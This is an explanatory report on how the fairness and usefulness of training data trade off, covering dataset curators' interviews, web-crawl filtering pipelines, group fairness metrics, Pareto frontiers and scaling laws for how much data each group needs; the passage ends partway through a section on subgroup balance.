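# Fairness and utility in training data: small curated datasets versus web-scale corpora

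## The two kinds of dataset and the choice between them

A machine-learning model learns from a collection of examples called its training dataset. People build these datasets in two broad ways. Some choose, collect or check every item individually, which yields a small curated dataset of a few thousand to a few million items. Others run programs that gather a web-scale corpus from the public web, with billions of images or trillions of words, far more than anyone can look through. The makers of a small dataset can ask permission of the people in it, find out where each item came from and label fine distinctions, but capable general-purpose models have learned from web-scale corpora. In both cases, curation means deciding what to include, how to label it and what to remove, whether a person or a program carries out those decisions.

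### What dataset makers say about scale

Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 dataset curators who had faced this choice. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes each and took place between November 2023 and March 2024. Every curator had built at least one dataset with fairness as an aim, and the interviewers let each define "fair". The definitions concerned who appears in the data, how curators treat the people who supply and label it, and how openly they release the dataset.

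The curators disagreed about how big a dataset should be. One would ideally "design smaller datasets for smaller models for specific applications", and expected nothing built for South Asia as a whole to work properly because the region is too varied. Another thought that datasets with billions of entries were too large to oversee, so unfair material could go unnoticed. A curator in industry was "a bit skeptical" that people would openly train on fair datasets "unless they're very large". A fourth saw technical reasons to want large open datasets but ethical reasons not to. One curator said that scraping the web may be the most efficient way to collect data, but that getting diverse data ethically is "really hard and really expensive".

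Some of them, including the industry sceptic, responded by turning to evaluation datasets instead, which people use to test a finished model rather than train it. An evaluation set can be small and still show that a model fails more often on one group than on another, but it doesn't change the data the model learned from.

These interviews are good evidence of how curators reason, but weaker evidence of how common each view is. Zhao and colleagues contacted 204 people and interviewed 30. Nineteen of the 30 worked in Northern America and one in Southern Asia; 23 were at universities and only four in industry, where most of the largest training runs take place. Sony Research paid for the study. Testing a curator's prediction that small datasets will work better for a region, or that nobody will train on them, requires experiments with models.

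### How a web crawl becomes a training dataset

Web text can serve as training data because nobody has to label it. Developers split the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and train a language model to predict a token from the text around it, so the right answer is already in the text. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses broad data of this kind. Developers then adapt the model to particular uses with much smaller datasets.

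Images also need accompanying text, which the web supplies. Many web pages attach a short description, called alt-text, to each picture so that screen-reading software can read it aloud to blind visitors. OpenAI's CLIP, an influential early model trained on image-text pairs, learned from 400 million of them by matching pictures to the right descriptions.

In a web crawl, a program visits pages, follows their links and stores copies. Most public web-scale corpora start from the crawls of Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has been collecting pages since 2008. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that two weeks of crawling that month collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. Uncompressed, the pages fill 360 tebibytes (about 396 terabytes).

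Raw web pages make poor training data. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) documented in unusual detail how a web crawl is typically turned into a training corpus, and tested the main steps by training models with and without them. They began with DCLM-Pool, all the text they could extract from Common Crawl's archive up to the end of 2022. It contains 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens.

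Extraction means removing each web page's code and keeping its text. Common Crawl provides already extracted text, which many earlier corpora used. When Li and colleagues instead ran a stricter extractor on the original pages, the model trained on the resulting text scored 24.1 on 22 core tests, compared with 20.7 for the one trained on Common Crawl's text, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

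Li and colleagues next used simple rules to remove spam and similar junk. They then removed passages that recur across the web, since models tend to memorise what they see many times. Finally, they scored every remaining document with a quality filter, a small program trained to recognise useful text, and kept only the top tenth. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, under 2% of the pool.

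The last step is mixing, in which curators add material from other sources. For their largest training run, Li and colleagues added collections of computer code and mathematics, which brought the total to 4.1 trillion tokens.

At each of these steps, people make decisions about kinds of document. They pick a rule, a threshold or a source, look at test scores, perhaps glance at a sample, and run the program over everything else. When people build a small curated dataset, they decide on each photograph or sentence individually.

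Image-text corpora are built in a similar way. For *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) took about 50 billion images with alt-text from Common Crawl and discarded tiny files and nearly empty descriptions. They then used CLIP to score how well each description matched its image. Dropping the poor matches removed around 90% of the images and left 5.85 billion pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion have English text and 2.26 billion have text in one of more than 100 other languages. Language-detection software could not identify the language of the rest.

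CommonPool is larger and deliberately less filtered, so that other researchers could test their own filters on it. For *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) found some 88 billion candidate pairs in Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, tried to download 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion. A filter for obscene, threatening or sexually explicit material removed about 19% of those. They also removed near-copies of images from the tests they planned to use, blurred the faces their software detected, and kept 12.8 billion pairs.

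### The sizes side by side

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset at the other end of the range, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. Participants were paid to send in pictures of themselves and gave their consent on a form that described how the data would be used. They can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Staff checked each image by hand to make sure that no bystander or licence plate remained visible. Four researchers worked on both the benchmark and the interview study. Sony AI took the same course as some of the interviewees and, in the benchmark's data card, ruled out its use as training data except in tools that assess fairness or reduce bias.

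The table therefore also lists MS-COCO and ImageNet, two older hand-labelled datasets that researchers did train on. The last column gives the time one person would need to look at every item for one second each, without stopping.

| Dataset | Contents | Origin | One second per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark | 10,318 images | Paid, consenting participants | Under 3 hours |
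| MS-COCO | 330,000 image-text pairs | Human annotation | 4 days |
| ImageNet | 1.2 million images | Human annotation | 2 weeks |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion image-text pairs | Common Crawl, filtered by program | 185 years |
| CommonPool | 12.8 billion image-text pairs | Common Crawl, lightly filtered by program | 406 years |
| DCLM-Pool | 200 billion documents (240 trillion tokens) | Common Crawl, text extracted by program | 6,300 years |

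People could in principle read a web-scale dataset, but the labor required makes it impractical. A thousand people working full time would need about a year to look at every image-text pair in LAION-5B for one second each. One second is enough to notice pornography but not to judge whether a caption demeans the person shown, and no amount of looking will reveal whether that person agreed to be included. Text is even less practical to review. At 300 tokens a minute, a careful reading of DCLM-Baseline, the small remainder left after filtering, would take more than 120,000 working years.

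The corpora in the table are unusual in being public. Li and colleagues note that the developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, three widely used model families, released the models but not the training data. The published size of Llama 3's training data is 15 trillion tokens, about four times the size of DCLM-Baseline.

### The argument that one side must give way

The curators' unease can be put as a short argument:

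1. A capable general model needs more training data than people can read.
2. A fair dataset needs people to read it.
3. So anyone who wants a capable general model must give up some fairness, and anyone who insists on a fair dataset must give up some capability.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold as they stand. Each is open to doubt.

Careful filtering can reduce the amount of data a capable model needs, but that amount is still far more than people can read. Gadre and colleagues trained CLIP models on different selections from CommonPool, with the same computing budget each time, and tested whether the models could sort ImageNet photographs into the right categories without having trained on that task. A model trained on the whole pool of 12.8 billion pairs got 72.3% right, while one trained on a strictly filtered 1.4 billion got 79.2%. At least for this test and budget, including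 the other nearly nine-tenths of the pool made the model less accurate. When the team cut the pool at random, larger subsets always did better, so the gain came from how the pairs were chosen. One person would still need 44 years to read 1.4 billion pairs at a second each.

The choice also depends on what the model is for. The curator who wanted small models for specific applications in South Asia was not trying to build a general one, so the premise about data does not apply to that plan. Even for general models, the data used after pretraining also matters. Gadre and colleagues' models recognised objects from different parts of the world better than models trained on ImageNet, but worse than models further trained on diverse curated datasets.

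The premise about reading is unclear because "reading" can mean several things. If the aim is to keep abusive material out, a program may be able to do it, though imperfectly. Schuhmann and colleagues ran such programs over LAION-5B, tagged most of the flagged material rather than removing it, and warned users not to rely on the tags to make a safe dataset. If the aim is accountability, outsiders can read the data after its release. Schuhmann and colleagues argued that open release gave the wider community its first chance to audit a dataset of this size, and outside researchers later found illegal material in it. That discovery supports openness and counts heavily against the filters. Schuhmann and colleagues had already said that curating the data for general use was beyond a single research paper, and had advised using it only for academic research.

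If the aim is consent, however, someone has to contact the people in the data, as Xiang and colleagues did, not just read it. Reading does not guarantee balance either, since readers have blind spots. One curator whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed said that even with a way to measure fairness, "you're probably overlooking something".

### Size as a substitute for reading

A large corpus is not necessarily a fair one, even though the web has room for everyone and a crawl of most of it might be expected to include everyone's words. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) made the best-known early argument for this point, under the heading "Size Doesn't Guarantee Diversity".

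Bender and colleagues argue that some people's writing is lost at each stage between the writer and the training dataset. Internet access is uneven, so younger people and people in rich countries write more of what is online. Harassment then drives some people off the large platforms, and moderators sometimes suspend the target while leaving the harasser's account up. Those who leave may set up their own forums and blogs, as older people have done to write about age discrimination, but crawlers find pages through links, and few links point to a small community's blog. Filters then remove more text, and collecting a larger quantity does not correct the proportions at any stage.

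OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, 8.8% to 15% were women or girls.

The figures make the claim plausible but don't measure it. The Reddit survey describes the site's users, but GPT-2 was trained on the pages those users linked to, most of which other people wrote. More importantly, the argument is about each group's share of the data. A group that supplies 1% of both a small corpus and a vast one is equally outnumbered in each, but the vast one contains far more of its writing, and a model might learn the group's language or concerns better from it. Bender and colleagues did not test this by training models on corpora of different sizes. They did establish that a token count does not show how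 well a corpus represents people, which needs separate evidence.

They advised teams to budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as that budget will cover. A team that gathers more than it can describe takes on what they call documentation debt, meaning that the dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. The largest dataset in their survey of language models was 745 gigabytes. Three years later, DCLM-Pool took up 370 terabytes compressed, roughly 500 times as much, and Li and colleagues listed fairness among the subjects their benchmark did not yet cover properly.

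## Stating what the dataset should be fair about and useful for

A team that collects only as much data as it can document still has to decide what the data should achieve. "Fair" and "useful" each cover several goals, and a dataset can meet one while failing another.

### Composition, process and release

Zhao and colleagues identified three concerns in their interviewees' definitions of fairness: composition (who appears in the data), process (how curators treat and pay the people who supply and label it) and release (how openly curators share the dataset and how clearly they describe it).

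FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs of faces, does well on composition and badly on process. Earlier public face datasets mostly showed white people, so Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, aimed for similar numbers from seven race groups. They took most of the pictures from a public collection of Flickr photographs. They labelled 7,125 randomly chosen faces to estimate which countries would supply the missing groups, and stopped using pictures from the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces. Three crowd workers judged each person's race, gender and age group by eye. The published procedure includes no step for asking the people in the pictures.

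Kärkkäinen and Joo used only Flickr pictures with Creative Commons licences that permit reuse. But the photographer grants such a licence, not the person photographed. Xiang and colleagues write that many dataset developers wrongly assume these licences settle privacy concerns. Of the 27 datasets they compared with their own, only four mention consent from the people shown.

IBM faced the same objection over Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million Flickr images meant to make facial recognition fairer and more accurate. According to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019), the people shown had not consented, and many photographers had never imagined this use of their work. IBM answered that the project was for research, that only verified researchers had access and that anyone could opt out. Restricting access can make the process fairer by giving the people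 in the pictures some protection, but it also makes the dataset's release less open.

There is no single right composition either. Kärkkäinen and Joo dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few of them. One curator Zhao and colleagues interviewed said that in a South Asian country race "does not manifest like it manifests for America". Another doubted that equal shares were the right aim when people use the model in an unequal world. In the benchmark Xiang and colleagues built, 44.7% of the images come from Africa and 4.4% from Europe, roughly the reverse of the usual imbalance. A usable composition goal must therefore name the groups and give a target for each.

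### Measures of fairness between groups

Most common measures describe a model trained on the data rather than the data itself. Computing them requires test items labelled by group, which may not exist. A curator of a geographically diverse dataset told Zhao and colleagues that "you are arguing in circles" without another fair dataset to test on.

**Performance disparity** is the gap between the groups that a model serves best and worst:

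performance disparity = highest group accuracy − lowest group accuracy

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) calculate it this way across income levels and world regions. The gap can be wide for a single kind of object. In *GeoDE* (2023), which introduced a test set of everyday objects photographed around the world, CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas and 67% in East Asia, a difference of 28 points.

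Kärkkäinen and Joo instead use the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' accuracies. The choice matters when accuracy is low. Accuracies of 10% and 5% differ by five points, as do accuracies of 95% and 90%, but with 10% and 5% the model is right twice as often for one group as for the other.

**Worst-group accuracy** ignores the best-served group altogether:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of (correct answers in g ÷ test items in g)

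*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) defines the groups by combining the right answer with other attributes. When the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, adding gender makes four groups. Models usually perform worst on blond men, because they are rare and a model can learn to treat gender as a clue to hair colour.

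Each additional attribute multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer images in each. Xiang and colleagues have 1,234 combinations of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. In a group of nine, one more mistake lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points, so the lowest accuracy among hundreds of such groups will look bad partly by chance.

**Representation bias** in a dataset is the largest difference between a group's target share and its actual share:

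representation bias = maximum over groups k of |target share of k − actual share of k|

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) do not set a fixed target for the mix of groups because the right mix depends on the context. If the target is half women and half men, and 80% of the images show men, the bias is the difference, 0.3. For a model, they replace the actual share with the average probability the model assigns to each group. They reason that a model should not favour "man" or "woman" for a picture with no evidence of either. To test this, they showed models 8,000 random ImageNet pictures and averaged the difference between the two probabilities.

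**Association bias** concerns what goes with what:

association bias = maximum over groups k and traits r of |share of k with r − share of everyone else with r|

Suppose a dataset labels 6% of its women and 1% of its men as secretaries. The difference is 0.05, and the association bias is the largest such difference for any occupation on the list. For a model, the calculation uses the average probability it gives to "secretary" instead of the share. Because the formula takes a maximum, adding occupations to the list can raise the result but never lower it, so figures from different lists are not comparable. In their experiments, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues averaged over occupations instead.

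A dataset with equal numbers of women and men has no representation bias, but it can still associate gender with occupation, for example if every secretary in it is a woman. A model that could not recognize gender would show neither bias, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that it might not be able to tell a caption about a mother from one about a father.

The **embedding association test** examines a model's internal representations rather than its answers. A model turns each word or picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compare four sets of embeddings. X and Y represent two groups, such as young and old people; A represents pleasant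 things and B unpleasant ones. Every item w in X or Y gets a score:

s(w) = average similarity of w to A − average similarity of w to B

The effect size d then compares the groups:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

If young people average 0.06, old people average 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.05, d is 0.8. Ghate and colleagues order the groups so that a positive d matches a stereotype documented in people, and they count 0.2 or more as a significant effect. For gender, X is women, because earlier studies found that people associate women more with pleasantness. A negative d means that the model associates men more with pleasantness, and only a d near zero is neutral. The test detects associations inside the model, but someone still has to check whether they change how the model treats people.

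### What counts as useful

Developers of language models often measure utility by loss on text the model has not seen. Loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. Measuring it requires no labels, but the result depends on whose text the developers set aside for the test. Another measure is benchmark accuracy, the share of right answers on a fixed set of questions or pictures. Both are substitutes for measuring usefulness to the intended users, which is harder to measure and can differ sharply from accuracy. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people. A program that always answers "no cancer" is more than 99% accurate but finds nobody who is ill.

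Benchmarks can also favour some users over others. Kärkkäinen and Joo cite an estimate that 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained models similar to CLIP on 10 billion image-text pairs each, using either English captions alone or captions in all languages, machine-translated into English. The English-only models scored higher on ImageNet (70.4% against 68.2%), so developers choosing data by that test would pick the English-only set. But those models scored lower on landmarks from 84 countries (43.8% against 49.5%), and one mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto.

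A developer who equates utility with ImageNet accuracy will therefore discard captions from the rest of the world and record an improvement, even if nobody intends to favor some regions over others. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) reports a similar pattern across models: as ImageNet scores rose, accuracy on household photographs improved almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa. The landmark test isn't neutral either, since Pouget and colleagues picked it for its geographical spread, and a developer whose users all live in Canada might reasonably give it less weight. The team has to state who its users are before it can decide which test measures utility.

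### Choosing between two models

Suppose 95% of a model's users belong to one group and 5% to another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four imaginary models.

| Model | Larger group | Smaller group | Average over users | Gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 89.0 | 20 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 78 | 79.9 | 2 | 78 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70.0 | 0 | 70 |
| D | 90 | 78 | 89.4 | 12 | 78 |

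Model A has the higher average, 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 70 = 89.0, compared with 79.9 for model B. B is better for the worst-served group, by 78 to 70. If 10,000 people use the model once each, switching from A to B means 40 fewer mistakes for the smaller group and 950 more for the larger group. For B to be better on a weighted count of mistakes, each of the smaller group's mistakes would have to count as much as about 24 of the larger group's. Someone whose first priority is the worst-served group will choose B whatever the weighting.

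Model C has no gap between the groups, but nobody is better off with C than with A, and the larger group is much worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down, and they trace it to measuring fairness only as a difference between groups. In cancer screening, it would mean missing more cancers in one group so that the rates match. They consider several defences and conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified for the decisions in which people now use machine learning. They propose setting a minimum that every group must reach instead. With a minimum of 75, models B and D pass and A and C fail, although the choice of 75 still has to be justified.

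Wilms and Heitz (2026) explain in *Fairness vs Performance* that these choices follow old disagreements about justice. Egalitarians look at the gap between groups, followers of the philosopher John Rawls look at the worst-off group, prioritarians give extra weight to disadvantaged groups, and sufficientarians ask whether everyone has enough. Wilms and Heitz also note that most mathematical fairness criteria cannot hold at the same time, so adding more of them to a dataset's stated goals does not avoid the choice. A team should at least publish the accuracy for each group, so readers can work out the average, the gap and the minimum.

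### The Pareto frontier

Model D matches A for the larger group and B for the smaller one, so a team that can build D has no reason to build A or B. Economists call an option Pareto-efficient when no available alternative is better on one goal and at least as good on the rest. The set of all such options is the Pareto frontier. Fairness and utility trade off against each other only along this frontier. A team whose dataset lies below it can improve one without worsening the other, and may be able to improve both.

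For example, Pouget and colleagues trained models on both kinds of data, either one after the other or mixed together, for about the same total number of steps. Accuracy on the landmarks only partly measures fairness, but it reflects how well a model serves people outside the countries that dominate ImageNet.

| Training data | ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 70.4% | 43.8% |
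| All captions, translated | 68.2% | 49.5% |
| All captions for the first half, English only for the second | 70.7% | 45.3% |
| Equal mixture throughout | 69.7% | 48.3% |

The English-only dataset was below the frontier, because starting with captions from everywhere and finishing with English scored 1.4 points higher on landmarks and no lower on ImageNet. The 0.3-point rise on ImageNet is about the size of the uncertainty in the English-only score. Beyond that point the two goals do conflict, since the equal mixture scores another three points higher on landmarks but one point lower on ImageNet, and no option in the table is best on both.

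Which models are on the frontier depends on how fairness and utility are measured. B beats C on both if fairness means the worst group's accuracy, but C is on the frontier if fairness means a small gap, because no other model in the table has a gap of zero. The measure of utility matters too. In one medical dataset examined in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026), six settings of a survival-prediction model were Pareto-efficient under one measure of predictive quality and only one was under another.

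Efficient decision rules are not necessarily decent, either. Wilms and Heitz studied yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bank should lend, and worked out the efficient frontier over all rules that use the same information about each person. They proved that under some fairness measures, some efficient rules favour the people in a group who are least likely to succeed, so a bank could satisfy such a measure by lending to the applicants least likely to repay.

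A team also cannot look up where the frontier is. *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* (2023) defines it as the best that a classifier could achieve with unlimited data and computing power, which nobody has. Estimates of the frontier can be too optimistic. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) tested an earlier estimation method on a standard dataset and found that none of the leading fairness techniques it tried could reach the estimated frontier. Finding a better dataset proves that the old one was below the frontier, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the old one was on it. A team that says fairness would reduce accuracy too much should therefore list the alternatives it tried.

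### Whether fairness can be measured

All of this assumes that a team can measure fairness, and some curators reject that assumption. One told Zhao and colleagues that it reflects a "positivist mindset", meaning one that recognises only what can be observed and counted. Another said that ideas of injustice change, so a definition fixed today will leave out wrongs that people have yet to recognise. Wang and colleagues, who rely on measures themselves, also write that inclusivity "cannot be reduced to a few metrics".

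Measuring can also do harm. Comparing accuracy by race requires assigning each person a race, and when people have not stated theirs, researchers guess from the picture. Xiang and colleagues warn that such guesses can entrench stereotypes and distress the people they misclassify. FairFace depends on these guesses, so people could object to the process that produced the labels used to measure its composition.

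People can't be held to a goal that nobody can check. One interviewee complained to Zhao and colleagues that in companies the language of fairness is "simply external lip service", which is easy when nobody measures whether a promise is kept. Measurement is also useful in discrimination cases. Wilms and Heitz explain that a court may ask whether the decision maker could have reached the same goal with less inequality. Answering that question requires some measure of both the goal and the inequality.

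The reply is convincing for accuracy and for each group's share of the data, where a model can fail a group without anyone noticing until someone counts. But it does not show that every goal needs a score. An outsider can check consent and pay from records, without a fairness index. Xiang and colleagues, for example, had their suppliers report minimum pay rates and compared these with local minimum wages. It is harder to settle by record or formula whether a caption demeans the person it describes, so a team can commit to asking people from the groups concerned and publishing their objections.

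## Estimating how much data the model and each group need

Once a team knows whom its model should serve and how it will measure success, it can estimate how much data it needs. Developers of large language models routinely do this by training a series of small models and extrapolating from the results. A team can try the same for a single group of people, though the estimates are much less reliable.

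### How error falls as data grows

Researchers describe the relation between data and error with a scaling law, which Wang and colleagues write as

f(x) = αx^(−c) + ε

where x is the amount of data and f(x) is the model's error or loss. The floor, ε, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The rest, αx^(−c), shrinks as the dataset grows, and the exponent c determines how fast. Halving it takes 2^(1/c) times as much data, which is four times as much if c is 0.5 and 32 times as much if c is 0.2.

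Laws of the same shape relate loss to compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, give the one that Microsoft AI fitted for its language model MAI-Base-2:

loss = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C ÷ 10^22)^(−0.177)

The predicted loss is 1.12 with 10^22 operations and 0.82 with a thousand times as many. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 50 times the compute. The curve is still regular enough to use for planning. Bu and colleagues used this law, much smaller models and the first three of MAI-Base-2's 95 saved checkpoints to forecast MAI-Base-2's final loss to within 0.3%.

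### How many tokens a large model needs

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) treats the loss above the floor as the sum of two terms, c_N ÷ N^(1/3) for the model and c_D ÷ D^(1/3) for the data, where c_N and c_D are constants. At the best split, shifting a little of the budget from one to the other makes no difference, which happens when the two terms are equal:

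D ÷ N = (c_D ÷ c_N)³

The right side doesn't depend on the budget, so a model with twice the parameters needs twice the tokens.

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a similar formula to more than 400 models and put this ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives DeepMind's model, Chinchilla, as the standard example and compares it with Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on almost a hundred times as many tokens per parameter. The table adds models from *K2-Horizon* (2026), DeepSeek (2026) and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), along with MAI-Base-2.

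| Model | Parameters | Active for each token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | All | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | All | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| K2-Horizon (smallest) | 3.7 billion | All | 22 trillion | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |
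| MAI-Base-1 | 1 trillion | 35 billion | 30 trillion | 30 | 860 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |
| MAI-Base-2 | 2.8 trillion | 80 billion | 50 trillion | 18 | 625 |

The last four models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The two largest are close to the 2022 ratio of 20 tokens per parameter if all their parameters are counted. But training compute depends on the parameters active for each token, and every recent model in the table is far above 20 when only those are counted. Microsoft AI puts the most compute-efficient range for its own designs at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter and typically trains its main models on 500 to 1,000.

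Developers train past the economical point because a smaller model uses less compute on every query, which can offset the one-time extra training, as *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) explains. The economical point is uncertain for the largest budgets. *Skaling* (2026) extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 operations and got about 380 tokens per parameter from the Chinchilla formula, but only 20 to 40 from its own law and from direct estimates.

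Even allowing for this uncertainty, a hand-built dataset is far too small. By the 2022 rule, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. A large hand-built set of five million documents, each 1,000 tokens long, holds five billion tokens. That is enough for a model with 250 million parameters, but the trillion-parameter model needs 4,000 times as many. Applying the 2022 rule to only 35 billion active parameters reduces the requirement to 700 billion tokens, which is still 140 times what the set contains.

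Developers can add to the supply of training text by repeating data or generating more. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-2 on some of its data more than once, so its 50 trillion tokens include repeats, and about 10 trillion of the tokens used for *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, meaning that other models wrote them. Developers must still find trillions of other tokens. Heavy filtering shrinks the supply. DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens would cover only 190 billion parameters at the old ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

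Small projects need web-scale text too. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two language models that a single researcher built, with 2.9 and 10.2 billion parameters. Each was trained on 1.02 trillion tokens, which is about a twelfth of the median for the comparison models that disclose a figure but still 200 times the size of the hand-built set above.

### A formula for one group

These laws predict average loss, which can hide poor results for a small group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore proposed a scaling law for each group g:

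error for g ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training items from the group, and n is the number from everyone. The first term is error that only the group's own data can reduce, the second is error that anyone's data can reduce, and δ is the error that remains however much data is added. The constants σ, τ and δ can differ between groups. Rolf and colleagues assume the formula holds only once a group has some minimum number of items.

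The paper gives a simple example in which both terms arise. Suppose a model predicts an outcome from the same characteristics in two groups, and the relationship is identical except that one group has a higher baseline. Data from either group helps the model estimate the shared relationship, but only a group's own data helps it estimate that group's baseline. If a team trains a separate model for each group, the other group's data has no effect and τ is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the task, σ is zero.

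*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when two groups share a model, data from either group can help both, but the same error in the model can harm one group more than the other if their characteristics are distributed differently.

If σ and p are the same for every group, the formula also implies that average error over the population is lowest when each group's share of the data is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1 ÷ (p + 1). With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data. An extra item reduces error more in a small group than in a large one, and up to a point this outweighs the small group's lower weight in the average. Even a team that cares only about average accuracy would therefore have a reason to over-represent minorities.

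### When a web corpus overtakes a curated set

The group formula allows a comparison between a small balanced dataset and a large unbalanced one. The illustrative example below assumes that σ² = τ² = 1, p = q = 0.5, δ = 0, and items from both sources are equally informative.

Take a curated set of 100,000 items, half of them from the group. The group's error is

1 ÷ √50,000 + 1 ÷ √100,000 = 0.0045 + 0.0032 = 0.0076 (after rounding)

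In a web corpus of n items, 1% of them from the group, the error is

1 ÷ √(0.01n) + 1 ÷ √n = 11 ÷ √n

With a million items, the web corpus has an error of 0.011, so the curated set is better. The two errors are equal when the web corpus has about 2.1 million items. With ten million, the web corpus has an error of 0.0035, less than half that of the curated set.

The next table repeats the calculation for other shares.

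| Group's share of the web corpus | Corpus size that matches the curated set | Items from the group in that corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 297,000 | 29,700 |
| 1% | 2.1 million | 20,800 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 million | 18,300 |
| 0.01% | 175 million | 17,500 |
| 0.001% | 1.73 billion | 17,300 |
| 0.0001% | 17.2 billion | 17,200 |

The web corpus always needs fewer than 50,000 items from the group to match the curated set, because everyone else's data reduces the shared part of the error. On these assumptions, a corpus the size of LAION-5B would serve a group better than the curated set if more than about 17,200 of the corpus's 5.85 billion pairs, or three in a million, came from that group. The curated set is better for rarer groups, and for any team that can't afford to train on so much data.

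The result depends heavily on how much other people's data helps. If it doesn't help at all (τ² = 0), the web corpus needs the full 50,000 items from the group, so at a 1% share it must contain five million items. If group membership is irrelevant to the task (σ² = 0), the web corpus is better once it exceeds 100,000 items, whatever the group's share.

### How well the formula fits

Rolf and colleagues tested their formula on five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, records of online students, and census data. They trained models on many subsets that varied in total size and in the shares of two groups, then fitted the constants, allowing p and q to differ between groups.

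Only the photograph dataset gave values of p near 0.5, and its τ was close to zero. For the other four datasets, p was between about 0.02 and 0.21. The illustrative constants above therefore match none of the five. When p is low, the first term shrinks slowly. Halving it takes 32 times as many items from the group at p = 0.2, and 1,024 times as many at p = 0.1. The effect of data from other groups also varied. In the skin dataset, images of older patients improved the model's results for younger patients, but images of younger patients did little for older ones.

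Adding data can also make a model worse, which the formula rules out. Of 16,965 skin images in one experiment, 7,401 came from a single study with a different mix of cases, in which every lesion was benign. When Rolf and colleagues removed these images from the training data, performance on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905 on a measure of how reliably the model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones (1 is perfect).

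The team also used the formula to plan data collection. They took a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, fitted the constants, and calculated the mix that should minimise the error for the worse-served genre. On average, this mix did better for that genre than either equal shares or the genres' natural proportions, without raising the overall error. But the recommended share for one genre in a new dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from nearly 0% to 82% across ten different pilot samples, and a team with only one sample could not tell how much its recommendation would change with another.

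### Predicting which groups need their own data

A team might instead ask only whether a group's share of the data matters. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict this from a pretrained model. According to its latent separation hypothesis, a group's share of the later training data matters to the extent that the pretrained model represents that group differently from others. If X-rays of women and men with the same diagnosis have similar embeddings, what the model learns from one group should carry over to the other.

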